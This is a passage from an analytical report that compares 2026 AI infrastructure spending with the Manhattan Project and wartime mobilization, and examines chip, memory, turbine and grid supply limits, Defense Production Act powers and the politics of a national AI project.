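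### What the bomb cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the same labor and materials would cost about $33 billion today. Amazon alone spent more than twice that on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. (Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power plants.)

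Share of GDP is a better measure of effort because it shows how much of its output a country gave up. Stine puts spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP. US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so the same share would be about $128 billion.

The Congressional Research Service, which published Stine's study, gives 1946 as the peak year, but that is probably a mistake. Stine also puts the project at 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year. Combined with the project's share of GDP, that implies federal spending of about 40 percent of GDP, which fits 1945 but not 1946, when it had fallen to about a quarter.

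Aschenbrenner puts peak spending on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4 percent of GDP, which matches Stine. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, uses 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for Apollo, but the Apollo figure covers everything NASA did at the time. Stine has Apollo receiving $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which would put the whole agency at about 0.6 percent of GDP, so Berg and Ho must be using a higher total for NASA. The right figure for the moon program alone is 0.4 percent.

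### What the companies spend

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720 to $740 billion after the third-quarter results, of which the companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. Each company's worldwide budget exceeds $128 billion, the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak share of American GDP.

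Some of that money goes abroad, and Epoch AI uses about 70 percent as the American share. Some of it also has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65 percent, and much of the rest went to its stores and deliveries. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that reported capital expenditure can also understate the buildout, because it can miss the data centers that companies increasingly lease.

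*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses the narrowest measure, based mostly on national statistics rather than company accounts. It covers data center construction, computers and networking equipment inside the United States, but counts computer spending as AI only when it is above the 2015 to 2022 trend. On this measure, AI investment was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

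| Spending | Share of US GDP | Multiple of the Manhattan peak |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | 1 |
| Apollo program, peak year | 0.4% | 1 |
| All of NASA at the Apollo peak (Berg and Ho) | 0.8% | 2 |
| AI investment in the US, first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz) | 0.8% | 2 |
| Four companies' 2026 plans, American part | 1.6% | 4 |
| Four companies' 2026 plans, worldwide | 2.3% | 5.7 |

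Juniewicz's measure is the best match for the Manhattan Project because it leaves out foreign data centers and ordinary office computers. It may be a little low, since any cuts companies made to other computer purchases to pay for AI would offset some of the growth. It is also out of date, because Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent over 50 percent more in the third quarter than in the first. If American AI investment kept pace, it reached about 1.3 percent of GDP, three times the Manhattan peak.

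Other estimates are higher. The research firm TS Lombard expected American spending on AI and data centers to reach about 2 percent of GDP in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*).

The totals over several years are harder to compare. The four companies spent $1.1 trillion between 2023 and June 2026, according to 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the *Financial Times*. The American share would be about $770 billion. If the Manhattan Project had spent 0.4 percent of GDP in each of its five years, the equivalent today would be $640 billion. Excluding spending on the companies' other business might bring the American total below $640 billion, but that figure greatly overstates the cost of the Manhattan Project, which spent very little in 1942.

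These percentages make the AI buildout look like a heavier burden on American industry than it is. Much of the equipment is imported, as Soto and colleagues note, while the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on American labor and plants. Higher prices also account for some of the increase in spending. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta attributed one rise in its forecast to more expensive components.

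AI spending is split among competing companies rather than going into a single project, and their data centers also run search engines, advertising and other firms' software. Fitzgerald counts how often these companies mention superintelligence when they present their financial results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October.

### War borrowing

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner also cites war debt as a precedent. He writes that the United States borrowed over 60 percent of its GDP during the Second World War, which he converts to more than $17 trillion today. Compared with the 0.4 percent of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project, this seems to leave room for an AI project 150 times as large.

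But the 60 percent is several years of borrowing divided by one year's GDP, while the 0.4 percent is a single year's spending. Over about four years of war, the borrowing averages 15 percent of GDP a year. It also paid for the whole war effort, including soldiers' wages, ships, tanks and hundreds of thousands of aircraft. Since the Manhattan Project took only 1 percent of federal spending at its peak, hardly any of the borrowing was for the bomb. War debt measures production mobilization and is almost no help in estimating the cost of a crash program.

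The AI buildout is small compared with the whole war effort. Tunguz (2025), a venture investor, puts spending on the Second World War at 37.8 percent of GDP and spending on late nineteenth-century railroads at 6.0 percent. His figures are rough, but the four companies' worldwide spending as a share of GDP is about a sixteenth of his figure for the war.

Aschenbrenner's scenario would require a war-sized effort only near the end of the decade. He projects that world AI investment will reach about $8 trillion a year around 2030, a quarter of today's American GDP. The war debt shows that a country can raise money on that scale, but the United States would start from a weaker position than in 1940. Axios' *America's capital crunch* reports that federal debt has passed $40 trillion, including what the government owes to its own funds. Even without a national AI project, the Congressional Budget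 Office expects debt held by outside investors to reach 120 percent of GDP by 2036, above the record from just after the war.

### The 2026 forecasts

"Situational Awareness" forecast about $500 billion of world AI investment in 2026. TS Lombard's figure is $800 billion, so Aschenbrenner's forecast was probably too low, even though people found his numbers extravagant in 2024. He overestimated AI revenue, which means companies have been willing to invest much further ahead of their income than he expected.

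He also forecast $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of GDP. That looks likely. Fitzgerald expects the four companies alone to reach it, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the largest data center companies.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $2 trillion in 2028 is harder to meet. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly 3 percent of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029. That would be about $1 trillion in 2028. Everyone else in the world would have to spend about another $1 trillion that year to reach his figure.

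*AI 2027* forecasts $1 trillion for 2026, which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as the cost of ownership of active compute. That includes chips from earlier years that are still running and their electricity, but not chips that a company has bought and not yet switched on. Capital expenditure includes those unused chips but excludes the older chips and the electricity, so neither $730 billion nor $800 billion can confirm or refute the forecast.

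If the $1 trillion in *AI 2027* is a yearly cost, it looks high by a rough estimate. The four companies will have spent about $1.5 trillion from 2023 to the end of 2026. If their equipment lasts four years, which is shorter than the six years Alphabet assumes for its servers, the annual cost would be under $400 billion, excluding electricity and equipment owned by others.

### Epoch AI's national project

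Berg and Ho calculate how much compute the historical budgets would buy, without recommending or predicting a national project. They assume that the money and political support exist and look for physical limits, so their calculation concerns only whether fast mobilization is possible.

They take the larger budget, NASA's 0.8 percent of GDP, which was $244 billion a year in mid-2025, and spend it for three years:

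- Hardware gets 80 percent of the money.
- Each dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip.
- Chips improve by 30 percent a year for the same price, so three years of purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or 3.99, years of purchases at the starting price.
- The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
- The chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed.
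- Less precise arithmetic, with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × (244 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so this run would be about 5,600 times as large. Berg and Ho round that up generously to 10,000, which fits the 2 × 10^29 FLOP in their introduction. They think the project could finish such a run by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend.

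This budget is NASA's, despite the title's reference to the Manhattan Project. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP, or $122 billion a year, the compute falls by half to 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP, about 2,800 times GPT-4. That would set the project back only six months, because compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year.

Berg and Ho check their answer against Nvidia's sales. They estimate that the United States already had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware and that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would have the computing power of about 27 million H100 chips. They calculate that it could perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so with the same 40 percent and 8-bit assumptions as before, the total is closer to 1.9 × 10^29. Both figures are close enough to the first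 estimate for this kind of calculation.

The Nvidia check also shows that the project wouldn't need extra money, because it would take over nearly all the AI chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. The American part of the four companies' plans for 2026 is about $510 billion, more than twice the yearly budget Berg and Ho had allowed.

### The missing gigawatts

Berg and Ho's power estimate is less convincing. They calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City's average use of 5.7. A server with eight H100s uses up to 10,200 watts. With 10 percent more for cooling and other overhead, that is about 1,400 watts per chip, or 38 gigawatts for 27 million. They assume chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, which cuts the total roughly in half. Then they multiply by 0.4, the same utilization factor they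 used for the arithmetic.

Without that last step, the answer is 18.5 gigawatts. The utilization factor belongs in the compute calculation but is hard to justify for power. Utilization is the share of its theoretical maximum arithmetic that a chip completes during a training run. Much of the shortfall comes from moving data and waiting for other chips, and this also uses electricity, so a chip at 40 percent utilization still draws a lot of power.

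Aschenbrenner notes that data centers run continuously at close to maximum power. His rule of thumb is one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which would put the same cluster at 27 gigawatts. Berg and Ho's total works out to 274 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling, while an H100 alone uses up to 700. Better chips explain part of that gap. Servers seldom reach their rated maximum, so the real figure is probably somewhat below 18.5 gigawatts. At 80 percent of that rating, it would be 14.8 gigawatts, still twice Berg and Ho's estimate.

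This changes Berg and Ho's conclusion that power wouldn't hold the project back. They argue that developers had newly planned 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants for 2027, and that the government could direct that supply to one site. That would cover 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5 gigawatts. Even a project on the Manhattan Project's budget would need about 9 gigawatts. At their price of $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts, 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, which is manageable. Getting enough turbines and transmission lines in time would be harder.

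Berg and Ho also write that a national project might begin because of a war over Taiwan, where Nvidia has its most advanced chips made. The war could then cut off the chips the project needed, although it would also give officials a stronger reason to push ahead.

The other problem is that some work has to happen in order. Developers prepare for a very large training run with a series of smaller ones, learning from each before starting the next. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A jump of about a thousandfold would need many such steps, and a larger budget can't make them all happen at once. Groves's superiors saved time by skipping the pilot plants. An AI project could similarly skip the smaller runs, but it might then train for a hundred days on the world's largest cluster and end up with a model that doesn't work.

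### What a government could still add

Private AI spending has already passed the level of the Manhattan Project, so another $122 billion a year from Congress would change less than Aschenbrenner's comparison with 1942 suggests. The government could do more by pooling chips, giving an AI project priority with suppliers, and approving construction.

Pooling compute would make the biggest difference to a single training run. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, an increase equal to about a year of growth. No company can do this alone because its rivals own most of the chips.

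The drawback is that people are already using those chips. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. A chip can't serve customers while it is training the government's model, and the customers' payments help buy the next generation of chips. A government that took over the data centers would have to replace that income or accept slower growth afterwards.

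Priority with suppliers would also help. The Manhattan Project had a AAA rating, and Berg and Ho expect a modern project to use the Defense Production Act to get similar priority for power equipment. In 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A better place in the queue might have helped Microsoft more than a larger budget, but another customer, often another AI company, would then have waited longer. Priority would therefore speed up one chosen project much more than the whole buildout.

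Easier permitting can increase the total buildout. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that willingness to spend no longer seemed to be the main constraint on training clusters, and that people in San Francisco were asking one another where to find 10 gigawatts of power. Faster approval for power plants and transmission lines would help every developer, with or without a national project.

Public money would become important again if investors lost confidence. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, $14 billion more than their businesses generated in cash, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the large data center companies to announce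 a spending cut within six months.

Wartime aircraft makers didn't face this risk, since the government had agreed to buy what they built. A similar promise to buy unused computing capacity could keep construction going through a stock-market crash. The government would then be paying for data centers that private investors had decided weren't worth funding, and it would need a reason other than profit.

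## Can chips and electricity be expanded as aircraft production was?

In 2026, AI companies had more money than their suppliers could turn into chips and power plants. The US government dealt with shortages in 1942 by converting factories to war production and deciding which customers would be supplied first. Conversion could work for some parts of the AI supply chain but is close to impossible for others. Giving AI companies priority could work wherever the supplier is American, but other customers would have to wait.

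### Lithography machines and chip plants

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each machine takes more than a year to arrive after it is ordered, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, and by July 2026 ASML was close to fully booked for 2027. No other factory could take over the work. Nikon and Canon make older kinds of lithography machine, but neither has sold an EUV model.

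ASML can still speed up production. It is cutting the time each machine spends in its clean rooms from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less and using research space for production. ASML (2026) planned about 65 standard EUV machines for 2026 and 30 percent more for 2027, and was studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that this would mean roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 in 2025. By October ASML expected even that to fall short of demand. A faster model due in early 2027 will help a little, processing 260 wafers an hour instead of 230.

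"Situational Awareness" estimates that making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year by 2030 would require TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, to build dozens of new plants. Each would cost about $20 billion and process 100,000 wafers a month.

Aschenbrenner's own figures imply fewer than two dozen plants. He assumes 35 H100-class chips per wafer, so 300 million chips a year would need about 714,000 wafers a month, or seven plants. His table of investment trends gives a larger requirement of four times TSMC's leading-edge capacity of 400,000 wafers a month, or 16 plants.

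ASML could barely make enough EUV machines for the 16 plants. If each wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times, one plant needs two million passes a month. A machine running nonstop at 230 wafers an hour can do about 166,000. Each plant would therefore need about 12 machines, and all 16 would need 193, nearly everything ASML hopes to build in 2027 and 2028. They would need even more in practice, because machines stop for maintenance. Memory makers also want these machines, and they accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

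Chip plants also take years to build. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production. Aschenbrenner would rather put new plants in Japan and South Korea, where he thinks construction works better. He notes that TSMC, which took about five years to double in size, would have to expand at least twice as fast.

Existing chip plants are easier to convert than car factories were. Phone processors and AI chips come off the same production lines, so TSMC can switch a line by changing the masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and waiting a few months for the new wafers. Aschenbrenner estimated that smartphones took close to half of leading-edge production in 2024 and AI chips less than a tenth. A ban on new phones, like the 1942 ban on new cars, would free a lot of capacity without building new plants. But the plants are mostly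 in Taiwan, where the US government can't impose such a ban.

### Memory and packaging

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. They can convert production lines for ordinary memory to HBM, though Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers for the same capacity.

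The memory makers have already moved a good deal of production this way, and TNW reports that the resulting shortage is raising the price of consumer electronics. This is the closest current equivalent to the end of car production in 1942, except that phone and laptop buyers are losing the memory because of higher prices rather than an official order. SK Hynix's chief executive said in August 2026 that he expected shortages through 2030. He benefits if customers believe him, because customers who expect shortages sign long contracts, but the memory makers are also spending heavily on new capacity. ASML expects its memory-related equipment sales to rise about 75 percent in 2026.

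Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on a single base. TSMC does most of it, and Intel and several specialist companies also offer it. Packaging needs less exacting equipment than chipmaking, so existing factories can be converted to it more easily. In 2024 TSMC bought a disused display-panel factory from the Taiwanese company Innolux to turn it into a packaging plant. Aschenbrenner named memory and packaging as the main near-term limits on AI chips and thought both would be comparatively easy to expand, but memory has proved harder than he expected.

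### Gas for 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner projects that around 2030 a single training cluster will use 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of current American electricity production. He would run it on natural gas from the Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania. He estimates that this would take about 1,200 new wells, each producing 10 million cubic feet a day. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs would finish in ten months.

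The chapter gives several figures for how much electricity a given amount of gas produces, and they lead to different numbers of wells. The highest figure is for combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the exhaust heat to make steam that drives a second.

| Figure used | Gas needed per day | Wells | Time with 40 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's stated total | 12 billion cubic feet | 1,200 | 10 months |
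| His rate for combined-cycle plants | 14.4 billion cubic feet | 1,440 | 12 months |
| His general rate of 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot | 18.5 billion cubic feet | 1,850 | 15 months |
| His rate for simpler generators | 24 billion cubic feet | 2,400 | 20 months |

The stated total is too low, because it would require power plants to turn about 66 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, slightly more than the most efficient plants achieve. Aschenbrenner also underestimates how many new wells would be needed to replace those that run dry. He says two a month would be enough, but the cluster would burn about 365 billion cubic feet of gas a month, and he assumes that a well yields 20 billion over its lifetime. The cluster would therefore need 18 new wells a month, and six rigs instead of one.

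Neither correction weakens his argument much. The Marcellus had about 80 working rigs in 2019, twice as many as when he was writing, and American gas output had more than doubled in a decade. Drillers could probably supply the gas long before anyone finished the power plants.

### Turbines

Aschenbrenner recognized that generators and turbines would be harder. He estimated that 100 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $100 billion and that combined-cycle plants would take about two years to build. Prices have since risen. GE Vernova (2026), the American turbine maker, told investors in July that its orders in the first half of the year were priced more than 20 percent above those of late 2025. Even at three times Aschenbrenner's estimate, the plants would cost less than a third as much as the trillion-dollar cluster they powered.

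The two-year estimate has held up less well. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova had 62 gigawatts of orders and reservations in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). A year later it had 122, according to Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026). Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026) reports that the company expects at least 130 by the end of 2026. Its factories make 20 gigawatts a year and are mostly sold out through 2030. The company expected to sell over half of its 2031 production by the end of 2026.

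Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 gigawatts and a waiting time of about three years in August, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). The company planned to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts in 2026. Mitsubishi was working to double its 2024 capacity.

Installing and testing a large turbine can take another 18 months after it arrives. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 to start running in 2032 and 2033. Two years is therefore reasonable for building a plant whose turbines are ready, but a new customer ordering in 2026 would wait at least four years for a large GE Vernova turbine to start running.

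A government could get gas turbines ahead of other buyers. The steam turbine supplies about a third of a combined-cycle plant's power, so 100 gigawatts of these plants would need about 67 gigawatts of gas turbines. This is the amount to compare with manufacturers' figures if those count only gas turbines. GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts a year from 2028. The table assumes that the project takes every turbine from January 2027 and that output in 2029 is no higher than in 2028.

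| Turbines available to the project | Last turbine ships | Last turbine starts work |
|---|---|---|
| All of GE Vernova's output | December 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| All of GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's output | October 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Aschenbrenner's date is barely possible in the second case, but power companies in other countries would get almost no large turbines for nearly two years. GE Vernova has customers in 26 countries, and traditional buyers such as utilities, not data centers, account for about 80 percent of its contracted capacity.

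Smaller turbines are quicker to install. Aeroderivatives, which are based on jet engines, can start running about six months after delivery, and some customers use them while waiting for larger machines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026. Some can also be converted from existing engines, as when the American company ProEnergy rebuilt used airliner engines as generators. Aeroderivatives burn more gas than larger turbines for the same electricity. But S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) quotes Siemens Energy's head of investor relations as saying that buyers now care more about speed than efficiency.

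### Transformers, grid connections and workers

Power plants and data centers also need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and switchgear, which controls and disconnects circuits. In 2025, large transformers took roughly two to three years to arrive. Dozens of companies make them, but the United States imports most of its largest units. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova booked $800 million of American transformer orders, which its factories around the world will fill. It has also agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes high-voltage grid equipment in 11 factories, but the purchase won't by itself increase production.

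Switchgear has been easier to expand. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one type in 2025 and planned to ship 10,500 in 2026 by adding shifts and automation at its existing factories.

A project that draws on the public grid also needs a connection, and utilities in crowded areas such as northern Virginia have quoted waits of up to seven years. Texas paused grid approvals for data centers in August 2026, although Aschenbrenner had thought America could build like no other country, "at least in red states". His proposed changes to transmission rules would do little in Texas, because the federal regulator he wants to reform has no authority over most of the state's grid.

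Building the plants also requires skilled workers. Strazik says that customers are using small turbines partly to gain time while they secure construction contractors for the early 2030s. GE Vernova began hiring for its expansion in Greenville, South Carolina, more than a year in advance, and trained the new workers beside experienced ones. Contractors can recruit laborers quickly, but an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Wartime aircraft factories taught each new worker one small operation, which is harder to do on a building site where the work changes every week.

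| Part of the supply chain | Lead time in 2025 or 2026 | Main suppliers | Could existing factories convert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | More than a year, with 2027 nearly full by July 2026 | ASML | No |
| Leading-edge chip plants | Two to four years to build | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Lines that make phone chips can switch |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortages expected through 2030 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes, from ordinary memory |
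| Advanced packaging | One to two years for a new plant | TSMC, Intel and specialist firms | Some can |
| Large gas turbines | About three years at Siemens Energy, 2031 at GE Vernova | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | Only for smaller turbines |
| Large transformers | Two to three years | Dozens worldwide | Rarely |
| Grid connections | Often several years | The local utility or grid operator | Does not apply |
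| Construction labor | Some contractors booking for the early 2030s | Many firms | Workers can retrain, some of them slowly |

### Four months in Memphis

The best evidence for optimism is Colossus, the training cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. Berg and Ho say construction took just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. xAI converted a former Electrolux appliance factory to house 100,000 Nvidia chips, and brought in portable gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time.

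Its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, when Epoch AI put it at about 946 megawatts. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the largest training cluster would use about one gigawatt in 2026. His prediction was almost right, despite the permits and regulations he complained about.

At 1,400 watts per chip, the first Colossus would have used about 140 megawatts. Growing from there to 946 megawatts in two years means doubling about every nine months, and at that pace the largest cluster would reach 100 gigawatts in 2031. Two data centers are weak evidence for a trend, and their owner was able to grow this fast by getting priority for equipment that other companies had already designed and were making. Colossus took a small share of the world's chips and turbines, whereas a 100-gigawatt cluster would be over a hundred times the size of Colossus 2 and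 would have to wait for suppliers to expand.

The precedents for large power plants are mixed. Berg and Ho cite earlier Epoch AI work that found plants above three gigawatts take about five years to build. They also cite Egypt, where Siemens and its partners built about 14 gigawatts of gas plants in roughly three years after a 2015 contract. Aschenbrenner's construction schedule was achievable with a determined government and a manufacturer that had turbines to sell.

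### What the Defense Production Act can do

The Defense Production Act's powers over orders and materials apply only to national defense, which the law defines to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Turbines for a government AI project could plausibly qualify, and American suppliers would generally have to accept orders for them. If Congress provides the money, the government can also lend to manufacturers, promise to buy their output and install equipment in their factories. Most of these powers expire every few years unless Congress renews them.

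Berg and Ho count more than 100 uses of the Defense Production Act during the Covid pandemic. In April 2020 the government used it for a contract with General Motors, which converted an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and delivered 30,000 ventilators by the end of August. General Motors copied a machine that a small company, Ventec, already made. As with most of the aircraft of 1942, the hard part was producing an existing design in large numbers.

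But a priority order can't increase the supply of turbine castings. The act also doesn't suspend environmental law or state control over power lines, and it doesn't allow wage or price controls without further approval from Congress.

Berg and Ho also write that the government could use the act to requisition electricity from nearby power plants. This overstates the act's reach, because the part that let the president requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a plant to run during an emergency, but such an order doesn't transfer ownership. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority.

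The act's biggest limitation for AI is that it applies only to companies under American jurisdiction, which covers TSMC's plants in Arizona but not those in Taiwan. It can't make SK Hynix's and Samsung's plants in South Korea, or ASML's in the Netherlands, fill American orders first. Taiwan and South Korea took 63 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 and the United States 13 percent, so most of the new capacity will also be abroad.

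The US government can still ask allies such as South Korea and the Netherlands to prioritize its defense orders under reciprocal agreements, but companies mostly comply voluntarily. It also has leverage over ASML, which makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Withholding those light sources could stop ASML's production but couldn't speed it up.

Taking priority over an ally can also backfire. GE Vernova has more than ten gigawatts of large turbines running or under contract in Taiwan. If an American project took the turbines still on order, Taiwan, which makes the project's chips, would have less electricity.

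### Are the barriers "entirely self-made"?

Aschenbrenner's claim that the barriers to an American buildout are "entirely self-made" is most accurate for permits. Permitting can delay a pipeline or transmission line for years, and the government could change many of the rules, but that wouldn't by itself produce more turbines.

Some delays come from manufacturers' doubts about future demand rather than from legal or technical limits. Turbine makers could build more factories but fear that demand will fall before they recover the cost. GE Vernova is raising its output to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030 inside its existing buildings, and an analyst quoted by Jaffe said that even this would depend on firm orders. Aschenbrenner worried that TSMC would also hold back, because he thought its expectations for AI were far too low. Wartime aircraft makers had the same fear of falling demand, and the government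 dealt with it by paying for plants itself.

| Cause of delay | Type | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal permits for pipelines, plants and power lines | Legal | Shorten or waive many reviews, with help from Congress |
| State rules and the Texas pause | Legal, with real limits on the grid behind some of them | Override some rules, but still have to build lines and plants |
| Manufacturers' fear of overbuilding | Commercial | Promise to buy the output or pay for the factory |
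| Turbine parts, transformers and installation | Technical | Change who gets them first, and pay for more capacity |
| Skilled workers | Technical | Pay for training and higher wages |
| EUV machines, leading-edge chips and most HBM | Technical and foreign | Negotiate with allies and help pay for expansion |

The description "entirely self-made" was more accurate in June 2024, before the rush for turbines. A company that ordered 20 gigawatts of turbines then might have had many of them running by 2028, if regulators had let it build. By late 2026, removing every American permit requirement would still help, especially with transmission lines, but GE Vernova's turbines would remain mostly sold out through 2030.

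Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) reported in January that GE Vernova was in frequent talks with the Trump administration about raising production. The company has since announced its target of 30 gigawatts a year.

### Idle workers and full order books

Wartime aircraft makers also had more orders than they could fill. But the economy had idle workers at first, and the government could later redirect metal, machine tools and managers from the car industry.

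Suppliers to the AI industry have smaller reserves to draw on. Siemens Energy's backlog of €164 billion is almost four times its annual revenue, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026). If AI puts office workers out of work, they won't have the skills to cast turbine blades. The largest reserves are in consumer electronics, which still uses a lot of memory and leading-edge chip capacity that AI could take over. Electricity has no reserve of that kind, because the same turbines supply homes, hospitals and factories.

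Output of chip equipment and turbines is planned to grow much more slowly than aircraft production did in the war. If ASML goes from 44 EUV machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028, its output will double about every 27 months. GE Vernova's turbine output would double about every three years, rising from about 12 gigawatts a year in early 2026 to 30 gigawatts in 2030. Heavy bomber output doubled in less than four months in 1942. An emergency program could beat these plans, because the companies that made them worry about losing money, but it would first have to expand those companies' suppliers. GE Vernova, for example, needs extra castings and forgings in 2027 before it can make more turbines in 2028.

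A government that wanted a 100-gigawatt cluster soon after 2030 would need an equivalent of the early aircraft orders. It would have to pay for foundries, transformer plants and apprenticeships in about 2027, before it knew whether the cluster was worth building.

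## Do the political conditions for a wartime AI project exist?

Funding foundries and transformer plants years before anyone needs them takes money and legal powers that the US government has seldom had outside a major war. Roosevelt had both because of an unusual political situation. The table compares six parts of that situation with the situation for AI in late 2026.

| Condition | United States in 1942 | AI in late 2026 |
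|---|---|---|
| Declared war | Against Japan, Germany and Italy | None |
| Broad consent | Almost unanimous in Congress after Pearl Harbor | The parties disagree about regulation, and neither is pushing for a merged project |
| Single buyer | The government, for nearly all weapons | Companies sell to the public and to businesses |
| Secrecy | Few people knew the purpose of the bomb project | Companies release models and report their spending |
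| Rival believed to be close | Germany | China, though with no known crash program |
| Recognizable goal | A nuclear explosion | AGI, with no agreed test |

### War and consent

Congress declared war on Japan on December 8, 1941, with one dissenting vote. By the end of March 1942, it had given the president broad powers to allocate materials and requisition property. Political support had been much weaker before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In August 1941, when Germany already controlled most of Europe, the House voted by only 203 to 202 to keep drafted soldiers in the Army beyond their first year.

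That vote suggests how hard it could be to mobilize a country against a danger that most people only read about. Aschenbrenner expects frightening AI demonstrations to convince the public, and the response to Covid shows that Congress can spend enormous sums without a human enemy. But support for Covid restrictions weakened within months, while Americans put up with wartime rationing for over three years. A project that took over laboratories and claimed power equipment ahead of other buyers would need the more durable kind of support.

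Politicians in 2026 also disagree about AI policy. The Trump administration argues that regulating AI risks losing ground to competitors, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Many Democrats want closer oversight of private laboratories. Neither position provides much support for a merger under government command.

### Customers and secrets

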